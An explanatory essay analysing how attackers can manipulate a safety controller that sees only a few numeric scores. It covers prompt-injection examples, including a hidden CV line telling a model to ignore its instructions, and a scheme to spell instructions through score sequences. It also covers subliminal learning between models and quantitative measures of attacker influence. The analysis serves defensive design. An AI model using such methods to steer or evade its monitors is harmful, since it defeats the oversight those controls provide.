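# How much an attacker can steer an AI safety controller that sees only a few numbers

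## Why a safety controller might be given numbers instead of text

Companies that offer large language models (LLMs, the systems behind modern chatbots) to the public often add a safety controller, a second component that restrains the model. The controller chooses among actions such as leaving the model alone, taking away one of its tools or handing the conversation to a person. To choose well, it needs information about what is happening, and much of that is untrusted text, meaning text that an attacker may have written in whole or in part, such as a message, a product review or a web page the model has fetched. An attacker could use this text to manipulate a controller that reads it, so some designers have a separate model read the text and pass only a few scores to the controller. The attacker can still influence the controller's actions by writing text that changes the scores. Computer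 security, information theory and control engineering each offer ways to measure how much influence the attacker has.

A shop's support chatbot, for example, might answer questions about orders and issue refunds. Its safety controller has four actions: leave the conversation alone, withdraw the refund tool, pass the customer to a member of staff, or end the conversation. Suppose the customer is an attacker who wants a refund for goods that nobody bought. The controller has to pick an action after every message, and nearly all its evidence about this customer is text that the attacker writes. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes a real case in which someone tricked a car dealership's chatbot into selling a car for $1.

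### Prompt injection

Suppose first that the controller is a language model. Its developer writes a prompt to ask whether to restrict the conversation below, software pastes in the conversation, and the model's answer determines the action. The attacker can then add a line meant for the controller rather than the shop, such as a notice that this is an authorised test and that the correct verdict is "no restriction". If the controller acts on the notice, the attacker has carried out a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in data so that a language model follows them.

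Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive instructions and data as one string of text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) writes this as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the outside data and ‖ joins the two end to end. Whoever writes d can include instructions too. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older attack in which data typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which fix in advance what counts as the command, so that the database engine never executes the data. A language model has no such division to enforce, because it only predicts the next token (the next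 small piece of text) from everything so far. Training a model to prefer its developer's instructions, or marking the data as data, makes attacks harder without ruling them out, and a filter for known phrases fails because an attacker can reword an attack without limit. David C therefore advises developers to rely more on deterministic safeguards, built without language models, that constrain what the system can do.

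A model that only assigns scores is as exposed to hidden instructions as any other. In an example from the same post, a recruiter's system asks a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, distinguish direct injection, where the attacker types into the model's own prompt, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants instructions in something the model reads later. In the shop, a single message can be a direct injection against the chatbot and, once software pastes the conversation into the controller's prompt, an indirect injection against the controller.

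### From text to action

Taking the text away from the controller gives a pipeline with these steps:

1. A customer, honest or not, sends a message. This is the untrusted text.
2. A scorer, meaning a model or program that turns untrusted text into a few numbers or fixed categories, reads the message. The shop's scorer returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for hostility and one for signs of fraud.
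3. Ordinary software checks that the output consists of two whole numbers in that range and discards anything else. The numbers then pass along the score channel, which is the path from scorer to controller together with the full set of values that can pass along it.
4. The controller, here a few lines of code, compares the numbers with its thresholds, perhaps along with a running total from earlier messages, and picks one of the four actions.
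5. The action takes effect on the regulated model, the AI model whose behaviour the controller restrains. In the shop this is the chatbot, which reads the customer's message itself and writes the reply.

The scorer and the regulated model read the attacker's words, but the controller does not. Sharma (2026) describes *Gubernaut*, a system for keeping chatbots calm under provocation, which has the same layout. Its controller receives three numbers per turn. A controller that can only allow or flag is usually called a monitor.

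If the controller withdraws the refund tool in software at the fifth step, the chatbot cannot issue a refund, whatever the attacker has persuaded it to attempt. If the controller instead adds a sentence to the chatbot's prompt asking it to be careful with refunds, the chatbot reads both that sentence and the attacker's text, and may follow the attacker's.

### Where the idea comes from

The worry that unreliable information will corrupt a trusted process is much older than language models. In 1977 Ken Biba, writing about military computers, proposed giving every program and piece of data an integrity level, a measure of how trustworthy it is. *Modeling Integrity*, a university lecture by Young, lists three policies that Biba built on these levels and notes that only one, strict integrity, had much lasting effect. Under strict integrity, a program may read only data at its own level or above,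 and may modify only data at its own level or below. Information therefore can never reach a higher level, even through a chain of reads and writes. Biba's low-water mark policy lets a program read anything, but the program's level drops to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. The ring policy also lets a program read anything but keeps its level fixed, so the program must validate whatever it takes in.

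Strict integrity would bar the shop's controller from reading both the attacker's message and the scores, since the scorer computed the scores from that message. To respond to customers at all, the controller therefore needs an exception. Security researchers call this an endorsement, a deliberate decision to let a value derived from untrusted data affect a trusted decision. In this respect, the pipeline is closer to Biba's ring policy than to strict integrity, the policy now known as the Biba model.

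A second precedent comes from operating systems. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Provos, Friedl and Honeyman described how they split OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, into parts with different powers. Before the split, a programming error in the code that handled network traffic could give an attacker the powers of the machine's administrator. Afterwards, an unprivileged process handled the traffic and had to send a request to a small privileged process for anything that required special powers. The privileged process accepted only a short list of requests, which changed with the stage of the login, and shut down if it received an invalid one. For example, it would sign a value with the server's private key but would not release the key. Provos and colleagues counted about two thirds of the source code, including libraries, as running without privileges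 after the split, which would have limited the damage from several serious flaws already found in the program. They also warned that an intruder could attack the interface between the two processes, so they kept the list of requests short and checked each one strictly.

The parallel with scores is only partial. When the unprivileged process submits a password, the privileged process compares it with a password database that the intruder cannot write to. The shop's controller can check that a score is a whole number between 0 and 10, but it has no reference for checking whether 2 was the right score for this message.

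In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) applied the division to language models. He proposed a Privileged LLM, which takes the user's requests and can use tools, and a Quarantined LLM, which reads untrusted content, has no tools, and might "go rogue at any moment". Ordinary software carries values between them. Willison calls this software the Controller, but it does not make the decisions, so the safety controller in the shop's pipeline corresponds to his Privileged LLM. The Privileged LLM refers to an email or its summary by a label such as $VAR1 and never reads the contents. Willison allowed one exception, for when the Quarantined LLM only sorts text into a fixed set of categories, because software can then confirm that the output is one of them and pass it on. The score channel is built entirely on this exception, which Jacob and colleagues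 later extended to numbers by reducing each product review to two integers.

Willison called the pattern "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and one mistake that leaks untrusted text to the Privileged LLM wastes all the effort. In 2025 he accepted that the pattern had a flaw, which a Google DeepMind system called CaMeL addressed by checking the data that goes into and out of each step. Keeping text away from the component that decides does not make the values it handles trustworthy. In an example from Girrens and Wang, an AI agent stores an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account, and the next day the user asks the agent to pay it. The agent can follow this request faithfully and still send the money to the attacker, even though the attacker never gave it an instruction.

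### The attacker's powers, and three questions about them

In the shop, the attacker writes the messages and can put anything in them. The attacker may know the design, including which model does the scoring and what the thresholds are. It is prudent to assume this, since designs leak and many systems use public models. The attacker may also try repeatedly, rewording a message that failed or opening a new conversation. David C expects attackers to have to refine their attempts, and recommends logging and responding to failed tool calls partly for that reason. The attacker cannot change the shop's code, including the thresholds, the format check and the list of actions, and can put a number on the score channel only through the scorer.

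Other analyses make different assumptions about the attacker. Girrens and Wang also assume the attacker cannot change the system's configuration, but they trust the user and distrust the tools and documents, whereas in the shop the user is the possible attacker. Provos and colleagues assume the attacker fully controls the unprivileged process. For the shop, the equivalent assumption is that the attacker can make the scorer output any permitted pair of numbers. This is pessimistic if the scorer is good, but a guarantee that holds under this assumption does not depend on the scorer's quality.

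Claims about the safety of such pipelines often run together three questions that can have different answers.

Can the attacker give the controller instructions, that is, make it follow a rule other than the one its developers wrote? The false notice about an authorised test did this to the language-model controller.

An attacker may be able to choose the scores. A message may score low for hostility and fraud because it is polite and plausible, or because it contains a prompt injection aimed at the scorer.

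If the controller imposes no restriction when scores are low, an attacker who can get low scores can choose that outcome, even though the controller runs exactly as written. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the related observation that information can shape an agent's decision without having any authority over it. For example, a retrieved document may supply facts for a report without having the authority to approve a further disclosure.

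An attacker's control over the scores can also differ from their control over the action. If the shop withdraws the refund tool from every customer who has not logged in, whatever the scores, an attacker without an account may control both numbers perfectly and still get no refund. But if the fraud threshold is 7, an attacker who can only lower the fraud score from 7 to 6 can still change the action.

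### Bits, channels and what later steps cannot add

Information theory provides a way to measure how much information passes from the text to the scores. Its unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fair coin toss gives one bit. Learning the position of a switch with four equally likely positions gives two bits, because two such questions are enough to find it.

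Entropy extends the measure to outcomes that are not equally likely. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

the average uncertainty about X in bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is the uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty that remains, on average, after one has learned Y:

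I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

The four-way switch has an entropy of two bits. If it is wired to a lamp that lights in positions 1 and 2 and stays dark in positions 3 and 4, someone who can see just the lamp learns only one of those bits.

Channel capacity is the most information, in bits per use, that can pass through a channel whatever the sender does. Formally, it is the maximum mutual information between input and output over all ways of choosing the inputs. If one person lays a coin heads up or tails up and another reads it without error, the capacity is one bit per use. If the reader misreads the coin at random 11% of the time, the capacity falls to about half a bit. Capacity suits security better than a measurement on ordinary traffic because the attacker picks the inputs. Honest customers might nearly all receive the same two scores, so the scores would carry little information about their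 messages, but an attacker has no reason to write like them.

The result that ties these terms to the pipeline is the data processing inequality. Let X be the message, S the scores and A the controller's action. If the message can affect the action only through the scores, then

I(X;A) ≤ I(X;S).

Later steps cannot add information about the text that the scores did not carry. An expert who studies an enlarged photograph of the lamp still cannot tell position 1 from position 2. Likewise, neither a more sophisticated controller nor one that adds random choices can recover wording that the scorer left out. If an honest message and a fraudulent one have the same two scores, the controller must give them the same treatment, or the same odds of each treatment. The action, like the switch position, is one of four, so it can carry at most two bits about the message in any case.

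For a controller that remembers earlier turns, X has to stand for all the messages so far and S for all the scores so far. If the shop's software also passes the controller each message's length, its arrival time or the display name the customer typed, the inequality holds only when S includes those values too.

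## The claim that a controller which reads no text cannot be given instructions

Some designers who give a safety controller scores instead of text claim that no attacker can inject instructions into it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Prompt injection needs language, because an injected instruction is a piece of text.
2. The score channel carries no language, only a few numbers or fixed categories.
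3. Therefore no injected instruction can reach the controller.

The conclusion holds if both premises are true. Whether they are depends on what kind of component the controller is and which values the score channel allows. Even then, the conclusion rules out only instructions, and the attacker may still be able to choose the scores.

### What an injection needs besides text

An injection works only if the system that receives it can follow it. The shop's controller receives no text, and it could not follow text if it did. It is a few lines of code that compare two numbers with thresholds, so even if a fault let a whole message through, the code could not interpret a false notice about an authorised test. A language model used as the controller could follow such a notice, so it is protected from injection only if the channel keeps text out.

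Long before language models, attackers took over conventional programs by sending data that the code mishandled. Programming errors of this kind led Provos and colleagues to split OpenSSH. These attacks need no natural language, so the premise that injection needs language applies to prompt injection but not to every attack that makes a program misbehave. The shop defends against them with the format check, which allows only 121 possible pairs of scores, and a developer can run the controller on every one. For a controller made of simple code, the argument is sound as long as the format check works and no text reaches the controller by another path.

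### Injection and manipulation

Injecting instructions into the shop's controller would replace its rule with another, such as leaving the refund tool in place whenever a message mentions a test. Manipulation changes the scores that go into the rule but not the rule itself. Either attack may give the attacker access to the refund tool.

An attacker can use one message to inject an instruction into the scorer and, through it, manipulate the controller. For example, the message might contain a hidden line instructing the scorer, which is a language model, to return two zeros. If the scorer follows the instruction, the controller receives scores the attacker chose. A developer who checked only the controller would find nothing wrong with it.

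Researchers disagree about whether to call this a successful injection. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a formal account of attacks on AI agents, with computer-checked proofs. It defines an injection as successful when the language model follows an instruction in the text it has read, so that the agent makes a tool call outside its plan or the model corrupts a value that the plan uses. If a quarantined model only answers questions about untrusted text, an injection "can then only corrupt an answer", but Dongol lets the attacker choose how that answer depends on everything the model has received. The two zeros would count as a success by this definition. Jacob and colleagues, however, treat misleading values as a separate threat, "arguably distinct from prompt injection", and their guarantee does not cover them. A claim of immunity to injection is therefore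 unclear unless its author specifies which component is immune and whether a corrupted score counts as an injection.

*Trident* (2026), a design for AI agents that must act on what they read, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to deal with a caterer's email that includes an invoice. The model that plans the agent's actions never reads the email. It receives only answers from fixed, finite lists, and software checks each action it proposes. An attacker who writes the email cannot have the money sent to a new bank account, because the account number must come from the company's vendor records. The email can still determine which of three vendors on file gets the payment. It also supplies the amount, which no trusted record states. The policy limits the payment to $5,000 because keeping text from the planner does not ensure that the invoice is honest.

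### Gubernaut's version of the claim

Sharma makes the argument for the simplest kind of controller. Gubernaut uses a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to read each message under a fixed prompt and return two numbers. Intensity, from 0 to 1, measures how heated the message is. Valence, from −1 to +1, measures how hostile or friendly its tone is. Ordinary code computes a third number, repetition, from the recent messages. The model also returns a rough label for the emotion, which the controller ignores.

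The controller is code with no randomness and no learned parameters. From the three numbers and its record of earlier turns it selects a posture, which consists of a fixed instruction to the chatbot's model and a limit on temperature, the setting that governs how random the model's replies are. The postures are:

- Default: deliberate calmly and put the evidence first.
- Inhibit: answer the evidence and do not mirror the hostility, at a low temperature. The controller selects this after one very hostile message or a build-up of milder ones.
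- Reground: drop the current line of thought and find a new angle. High repetition triggers it.
- Recovery: treat the earlier tension as over. This applies for a few turns after an inhibit episode, provided that the latest message is not hostile.

An attacker can influence which posture the controller selects but cannot write a new one or reword an existing one.

Sharma concludes that "no injection channel to the controller exists by construction", and adds that nobody has yet tested this property adversarially. An attacker cannot use three numbers to give threshold code a new rule, and no experiment is needed to establish that. Testing matters more for the released software, which may differ from its design. Gubernaut Research, which publishes the system, reports that a round of hardening work on its code found four fail-open leaks. A system fails open when a fault leaves it unprotected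 instead of blocking whatever it was meant to check. These leaks may not have involved injection, but nobody could have ruled them out by reasoning from the design alone.

Sharma limits the claim to the controller. The attacker's messages still determine all three numbers, and a hostile request in a warm tone can score as friendly. The chatbot's model reads the attacker's words alongside the posture, and Sharma accepts that a capable attacker might persuade the model not to follow it.

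### What Gubernaut's evaluation measured

Sharma tested whether Gubernaut keeps chatbots calm, using Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model answered 17 single messages three times with Gubernaut and three times without it. Twelve of the messages were provocations, two were bait for the model's ego and three were neutral. Each model also went through five scripted conversations of ten turns, with attacks on its competence, gaslighting, flattery that turned to contempt, and provocation followed by an apology. All four models then rated every reply from 1 (calm) to 5 (highly reactive), which gives 16 combinations of generator and judge.

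On the single messages, the judges rated the replies with Gubernaut calmer in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and judge. The exception was GPT-5.5 with Gemini as judge, where the difference was −0.04 points. Sharma had specified in advance that all 16 should improve, so the result narrowly missed that target. The difference was statistically significant in 13 combinations, and in 11 of those it remained significant after a strict correction for running 16 tests. The size of the benefit depended heavily on the model. Gemini's replies improved by 1.12 to 1.80 points depending on the judge, while those of GPT-5.5, which was already calm, improved by at most 0.18.

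These results measure how calm the chatbot stayed when given scripts written in advance to upset it. None of the scripts was designed to obtain false scores or talk the model out of its posture, and no attacker watched the outcome and tried again. The 15 combinations are therefore no evidence for or against the immunity claim, and they don't show how easily someone could steer the controller by choosing words with the right tone.

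It is also unclear how much of the calm came from the controller. The comparison chatbots had a plain assistant prompt and lacked Gubernaut's instructions, temperature limits and scoring, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these features. Sharma's next planned experiment adds a condition with a fixed instruction to stay calm and no controller. In August 2026, Gubernaut Research's project page listed no result from it.

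A mistake during development suggests that this comparison could be important. The test software failed to pass valence to the controller, so the controller never used the inhibit posture, but the run still met its targets. Sharma attributes this to the calm default instruction, a document that tells the model about its identity and values, and the lower temperature. Sharma fixed the fault before the main experiment, but the episode makes it plausible that a constant instruction produces part of the measured benefit.

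In Gubernaut's favour, Sharma points out that the controller's internal measure of tension rose during sustained attacks and fell after the apology with all four models, and argues that a fixed instruction cannot do this. However, the controller calculates that measure from the scores by a fixed formula, so its fall confirms that the formula works as intended. The planned comparison would show whether users get better replies as a result.

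### Typed values for a language model

Jacob and colleagues apply the argument to a receiver that could follow written instructions if it received any. Their method, type-directed privilege separation, keeps Willison's division between a privileged agent and a quarantined agent, both language models. The quarantined agent may send the privileged agent values of four types: integers, floating-point numbers (numbers with a fractional part), booleans (true or false), and enums (a choice from a list of strings that the developer has vetted). It may also combine these values in arrays and other structures. Jacob and colleagues reason that none of the four types can hold an injected command, because a command requires free text.

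They built three agents, each with and without the defence.

The shopping agent looks for a product that matches a customer's request in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Jacob and colleagues added product reviews, and the attacker appended a false alert to one of them, claiming that the product was a banned substance and ordering the agent to leave the page. In the defended version, the quarantined agent turns each review into two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is. The privileged agent sees the median of each score and the number of reviews.

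The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. A malicious recipient replies asking for the user's calendar, including the descriptions of all events. With the defence, the privileged agent learns only which predefined time slot the recipient suggested.

The third agent repairs software based on a bug report, to which the attacker added a request to create an unrelated file. In the defended version, the quarantined agent reduces the report to a bug category, an estimate of the repair's size, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. Another model, which sees this summary but not the report, writes three repair plans. A quarantined judge that has read the report then returns the number of the best plan.

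| Agent | What counted as a successful attack | Attack success without and with the defence | Tasks completed without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | The agent visited the right product's page but chose another product, in at least 3 of 5 trials | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Calendar | A marker phrase from the private event descriptions appeared in an email the agent sent | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
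| Bug repair | The unrelated file appeared in the agent's submitted changes | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

Completed tasks rose by only three shopping requests out of 500 and one meeting out of 100, so the defence had no visible effect on usefulness there. It greatly reduced usefulness for bug repair, where successful repairs fell from 123 to 81 out of 180. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the wording of bug reports, which often contains details that a programmer needs but the permitted types cannot express.

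The zeros confirm that the separation worked against the attacks Jacob and colleagues ran. Each agent faced one fixed text requesting an action that only the privileged agent could take, and in the defended version the privileged agent never saw the request. An attacker who knew about the defence would aim the text at the quarantined agent instead. They could write a bug report that describes a plausible fault in the wrong file, or one that leads the judge to prefer the worst of the three plans. Neither would have counted as a successful attack on the bug-repair agent, because an attack succeeded only if an unrelated file appeared.

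The shopping measure is broader because it counts any diversion to another product. It would have included attacks that drove the review scores down, but the false alert contained no request for low scores. The median gives some protection, since one dishonest review among many can move it only a little, but a seller who wrote most of a rival's reviews could choose its value.

The quarantined agent selects no action itself, but it can influence the selection because the privileged agent relies on its values. Jacob and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue at one point that an attack on the quarantined agent does no harm overall because that agent has no control over which action the system selects. They acknowledge in their limitations that an adversary could use irrelevant information to mislead the privileged agent.

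### When the controller is a language model

Suppose the shop replaced its threshold code with a language model and prompted it with the two scores to choose one of the four actions. The attacker could still put only two numbers from 0 to 10 in the prompt. But a language model can respond to a number in ways unrelated to its size.

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, told Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct in its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) that it loved the number 23. This raised the probability that it would name "cat" as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%. Their explanation is that a model has far fewer internal dimensions than tokens in its vocabulary, so some unrelated tokens become entangled, and making one more likely also makes the other more likely. A suitable number had this effect for 12 of the 18 animals they tried.

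The effect seems to vary in strength. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested whether the numbers a model favours when told to love an animal also make it favour that animal. Across 18 animals and 1,110 number strings, the average correlation (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.11 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.08 in one with 70 billion. Two small Qwen3 models showed no positive correlation. These results cast doubt on entanglement as a general rule, but they do not rule out a large effect from one particular number.

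The wording around the number matters too. Zur and colleagues told the model to love the number, but the shop's developer would write something like "fraud score: 7", and the attacker could not change that wording. A bare 7 there is unlikely to make the controller abandon its task, but a language model doesn't offer the guarantee that threshold code does. It might treat a 7 more leniently than a 6 for no good reason, and an attacker who discovered this could exploit it.

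The narrow channel makes such quirks easier to find. If the rest of the prompt is fixed, the developer can test all 121 pairs, several times each because the model's answers may vary, and look for actions that make no sense. Nobody could test every possible customer message this way. Once the developer has chosen a good action for each pair, a table of 121 entries could replace the model. A language model is useful as a controller mainly when it sees more than a couple of scores, and exhaustive testing is then harder.

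### Numbers that spell out text

A score channel of two small numbers carries no language, but a longer list of numbers can, because computers store all text as numbers. In the common ASCII code, the list 112, 97, 121 spells "pay". A language model that received a long list of integers might decode it and treat the result as an instruction. Jacob and colleagues guard against this by limiting the length of arrays to "some small upper bound". They do not say what the bound is, and in both the calendar and the bug-repair agents, the quarantined agent chooses the array's length. The calendar agent's array can contain only time slots, which would be awkward to encode text in, but its safety still depends on both the length limit and the restricted values.

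A single integer can also encode text if it has no maximum. The character codes for "pay" (112, 097 and 121) can be joined into the number 112097121, and a longer number could hold a paragraph. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has room for about eight characters. The claim that an integer cannot represent a command is therefore false in general. It holds for the review scores because they run from 0 to 10, but a developer who declared a field to be an integer without setting a range would lose that protection.

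An attacker could spell out an instruction over several turns if the controller sees past scores. Suppose the shop's language-model controller sees the scores from every earlier turn, and the attacker can make the scorer return any pair. There are 121 possible pairs and only 95 printable ASCII characters, so each message's pair could stand for one character, and twelve messages would spell "allow refund". The controller would still have to recognise the encoding and obey the instruction, which seems unlikely unless something in its prompt encouraged decoding. Showing it a running total instead of the full list would prevent this. Threshold code isn't vulnerable, since it only compares the numbers with its limits.

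### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning appears at first to refute the idea that numbers are safe to pass on. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt telling it that it loves cats, and then continues thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers. Software discards any output that contains anything but numbers. The experimenters then fine-tune a "student" model, training it further to imitate the remaining sequences. The student never sees the prompt about cats, yet it names the cat as its favourite animal more often than before.

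*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of the experiment in which students named the cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers, against 8% for the original model. The figure was still 39% when the teacher had been instructed to hate cats, so the training had passed on the topic but not the attitude. Attitude sometimes mattered. Students named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and in 3% when the teacher hated it.

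Researchers are still studying how the numbers carry the trait. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2026) traces the effect to "divergence tokens", the rare points in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would predict different tokens. It also finds that the effect does not require the general entanglement that Zur and colleagues proposed.

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is fragile. When they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, the effect was strongest at an intermediate add-on size. It disappeared when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on context. In one test, the student model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used during training and 12.9% with no system prompt.

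The part about size now looks like a result of their training settings. *subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right …*, a July 2026 post on LessWrong, reports the effect at every size of add-on and in whole-model training, given an adjusted learning rate and enough data. Small add-ons needed about 10,000 sequences, while whole-model training used up to a million. The sequences also had to be varied, because training on the same 10,000 up to 40 times worked less well than training on 25,800 different ones twice.

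This work shows that numbers can change a model's behaviour without containing any message a person could read. But they do so through training, and the shop's controller does not train on the scores it receives. If the controller is threshold code, it cannot acquire a preference, and if it is a language model, reading scores does not change its parameters. It also receives only two small integers per message, while the experiments used tens of thousands of sequences. Finally, subliminal learning gives a model a lasting inclination towards a topic, whereas the attacker needs a particular decision about a particular refund.

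The comparison would be closer if the shop fine-tuned a language-model controller on its logs. The scorer would then resemble the teacher, and attackers who wrote many of the logged messages would have some influence over the numbers in the training data. None of these experiments tested that arrangement. Amjith and colleagues report that Cloud and colleagues found the trait passed only between models built on the same base model, the general-purpose model from which developers make specialised versions. A shop that wanted to train on its logs could therefore reduce the risk by building its scorer and controller on different base models.

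## Counting the values an attacker can produce

An attacker who cannot give the controller instructions may still be able to choose its scores. One way to measure this power is to count the different values the attacker can produce. Newsome, McCamant and Song (2009) developed the idea for conventional programs. They took a value inside a program and asked what an attacker could turn it into by choosing the untrusted input. If V is the set of these possibilities, called the feasible value set, then

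influence = log₂ |V|,

where |V| is the number of values in V. An attacker who cannot affect the value leaves it with one possibility, which is 0 bits of influence. Each doubling of the set adds one bit.

In one example, a program accepts a number from outside but checks its range before using it. A 32-bit number has more than four billion possible values, and the check lets through only 16, so the attacker's influence falls from 32 bits to 4. In another, the program tests the input and then sets a 32-bit variable to one of two values that differ in every bit. The attacker can change all 32 bits, but only together, so the influence is 1 bit.

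Newsome and colleagues wanted to reduce false alarms from taint analysis, which marks everything a program computes from untrusted data as tainted. It raises an alarm if a tainted value decides something sensitive, such as which instruction the program executes next. An attack that sends the program to an address the attacker chose sets off this alarm, but so does a server that selects one of several routines based on the request type. The researchers could distinguish real attacks from false alarms like this one by measuring influence, because there are far more possible values when an attacker can choose any address than when a request selects among a few routines.

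The shop's attacker needs only a low fraud score, not a free choice among so many values, so the flow can be harmful even if the attacker's influence is small.

### Why the count assumes the worst case

For a program with no randomness, influence equals channel capacity. The input determines the output, so the mutual information between them is the entropy of the output. An attacker who picks the inputs can make all the feasible values equally likely, which maximizes this entropy at log₂ |V|.

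An average over ordinary inputs can be much lower than the capacity. *NIFuzz* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2025) studies leaks of secrets, but the calculation for influence is the same, with an untrusted input in place of the secret one. One of its examples is a small function that takes a public number and a secret number. If the public number is a multiple of 4, the function returns the remainder when the secret number is divided by 4. Otherwise it ignores the secret. In the first case the secret can produce four different outputs, so the capacity is 2 bits. When both numbers are random, the first case occurs in only a quarter of runs, so the average is 0.5 bits.

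Suppose instead that the secret number is the attacker's text and the public number is a setting that the shop changes during the day. An attacker who waits for the right setting has the full 2 bits, so 0.5 is the wrong figure to plan for.

### Contamination and suppression

Influence measures how freely an attacker can choose an output, but not whether the output still contains the information it should. Clarkson and Schneider (2010), in *Quantification of Integrity*, measure these two kinds of damage separately. In their model, a program takes a trusted input T and an untrusted input U and produces an output O that is meant to be trusted.

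Contamination is the amount of untrusted information that reaches the output:

contamination = I(U; O | T).

The bar means the observer already knows the trusted input. Clarkson and Schneider equate influence with contamination for a program without randomness in which the attacker controls every input that is not fixed. Strictly, influence is the maximum contamination of such a program, which occurs when the attacker makes every feasible output equally likely.

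Suppression is the amount of correct information that is missing from the output. If O* is the output that a correct program would have produced, then

suppression = H(O* | O),

the uncertainty about the right answer that remains after seeing the actual one.

Clarkson and Schneider compare three one-line programs, each meant to copy t to o. The xor of two bits is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The figures assume that t, u and the noise n are each a single random bit.

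| Program | Contamination | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| o := (t, u) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| o := t xor n | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| o := t xor u | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The first program outputs all of t and the attacker's bit, which counts as contamination even though a reader could ignore it. The second has no untrusted input, but its own noise destroys all the information about t. In the third, the attacker's bit destroys that information instead. One bit of output can have a full bit of both contamination and suppression, because the attacker's information has entered the output and the correct information has been lost.

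A hidden hazard shows up as suppression. Suppose one refund request in ten is fraudulent, so that knowing whether a request is fraudulent provides 0.47 bits of information. If the fraudsters write exactly as honest customers do, every request gets the same fraud score, and the controller learns nothing about which ones are fraudulent. Suppression is then the full 0.47 bits. Contamination is zero, because a score that never varies carries no information about the messages. A developer who measured only contamination would find none, even though every fraud had succeeded.

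Some of the loss may come from the scorer itself rather than the attacker. To separate the two causes, Clarkson and Schneider subtract the least suppression the attacker can cause from the most. The noisy program loses one bit whatever the attacker does, so the attacker controls none of the loss. In the third program, the attacker can destroy the bit by choosing u at random or preserve it by keeping u constant, so the attacker controls one bit.

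This measure fits a safety controller imperfectly. If u is always 1, the third program always outputs the opposite of t, yet suppression is zero because anyone who knew this could reverse the output. The shop's threshold code would not reverse it, so it would be wrong every time. Clarkson and Schneider also assume, for simplicity, that the attacker cannot see the trusted input, whereas a fraudster knows that the request is fraudulent.

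Their alternative definition, based on the receiver's beliefs, deals better with a deceived receiver. For a single case, suppression is −log₂ of the probability the receiver gives to the truth after seeing the output. If a low score leads the shop to put the chance of fraud at 1%, and the customer is a fraudster, suppression is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Suppression grows without limit as the shop becomes more confident of the wrong answer.

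A defence called ChannelGuard demonstrates that a gate with few possible decisions can still lose the information that matters. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, place gates between the models in a multi-agent system. Each gate compares the sentences in a text with 20 known attack phrases. It then passes the text, cuts it to its first two sentences or blocks it. With three possible outcomes, the decision carries at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, about the text. Hossain and colleagues tested it with 30 attacks of each kind per model:

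| Model | Direct injection, without and with the gates | Reworded attack, without and with the gates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 80% → 3% | 63% → 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% → 10% | 57% → 57% |
| GPT-5 | 33% → 17% | 67% → 67% |

The limit of 1.58 bits is the same in both columns. The gates stopped most direct injections on the two smaller models, but rewording an attack hid it from the gates almost completely. The limit also applies only to the gate's decision. When a gate passes a text, the next model reads the text itself, which can carry far more than 1.58 bits.

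### The count for a score channel

The shop's 121 possible pairs of scores amount to log₂ 121, or 6.92 bits. Gubernaut's scores have ranges, but counting their possible values also requires a resolution. If we assume two decimal places for illustration, intensity has 101 possible values and valence has 201, which gives 20,301 pairs.

| What passes along the channel | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
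| Two integers from 0 to 10 | 121 | 6.92 |
| The same, plus a signal that the format check failed | 122 | 6.93 |
| Intensity and valence at one decimal | 231 | 7.85 |
| Intensity and valence at two decimals | 20,301 | 14.3 |
| The same, plus repetition from 0 to 1 at two decimals | 2,050,401 | 21.0 |

Repetition belongs in the count because ordinary code computes it from messages that the attacker writes. Rounding intensity and valence to one decimal instead of two would remove more than six bits from the pair. If the system passed them on as unrounded 64-bit numbers, the format would limit the pair only to 128 bits.

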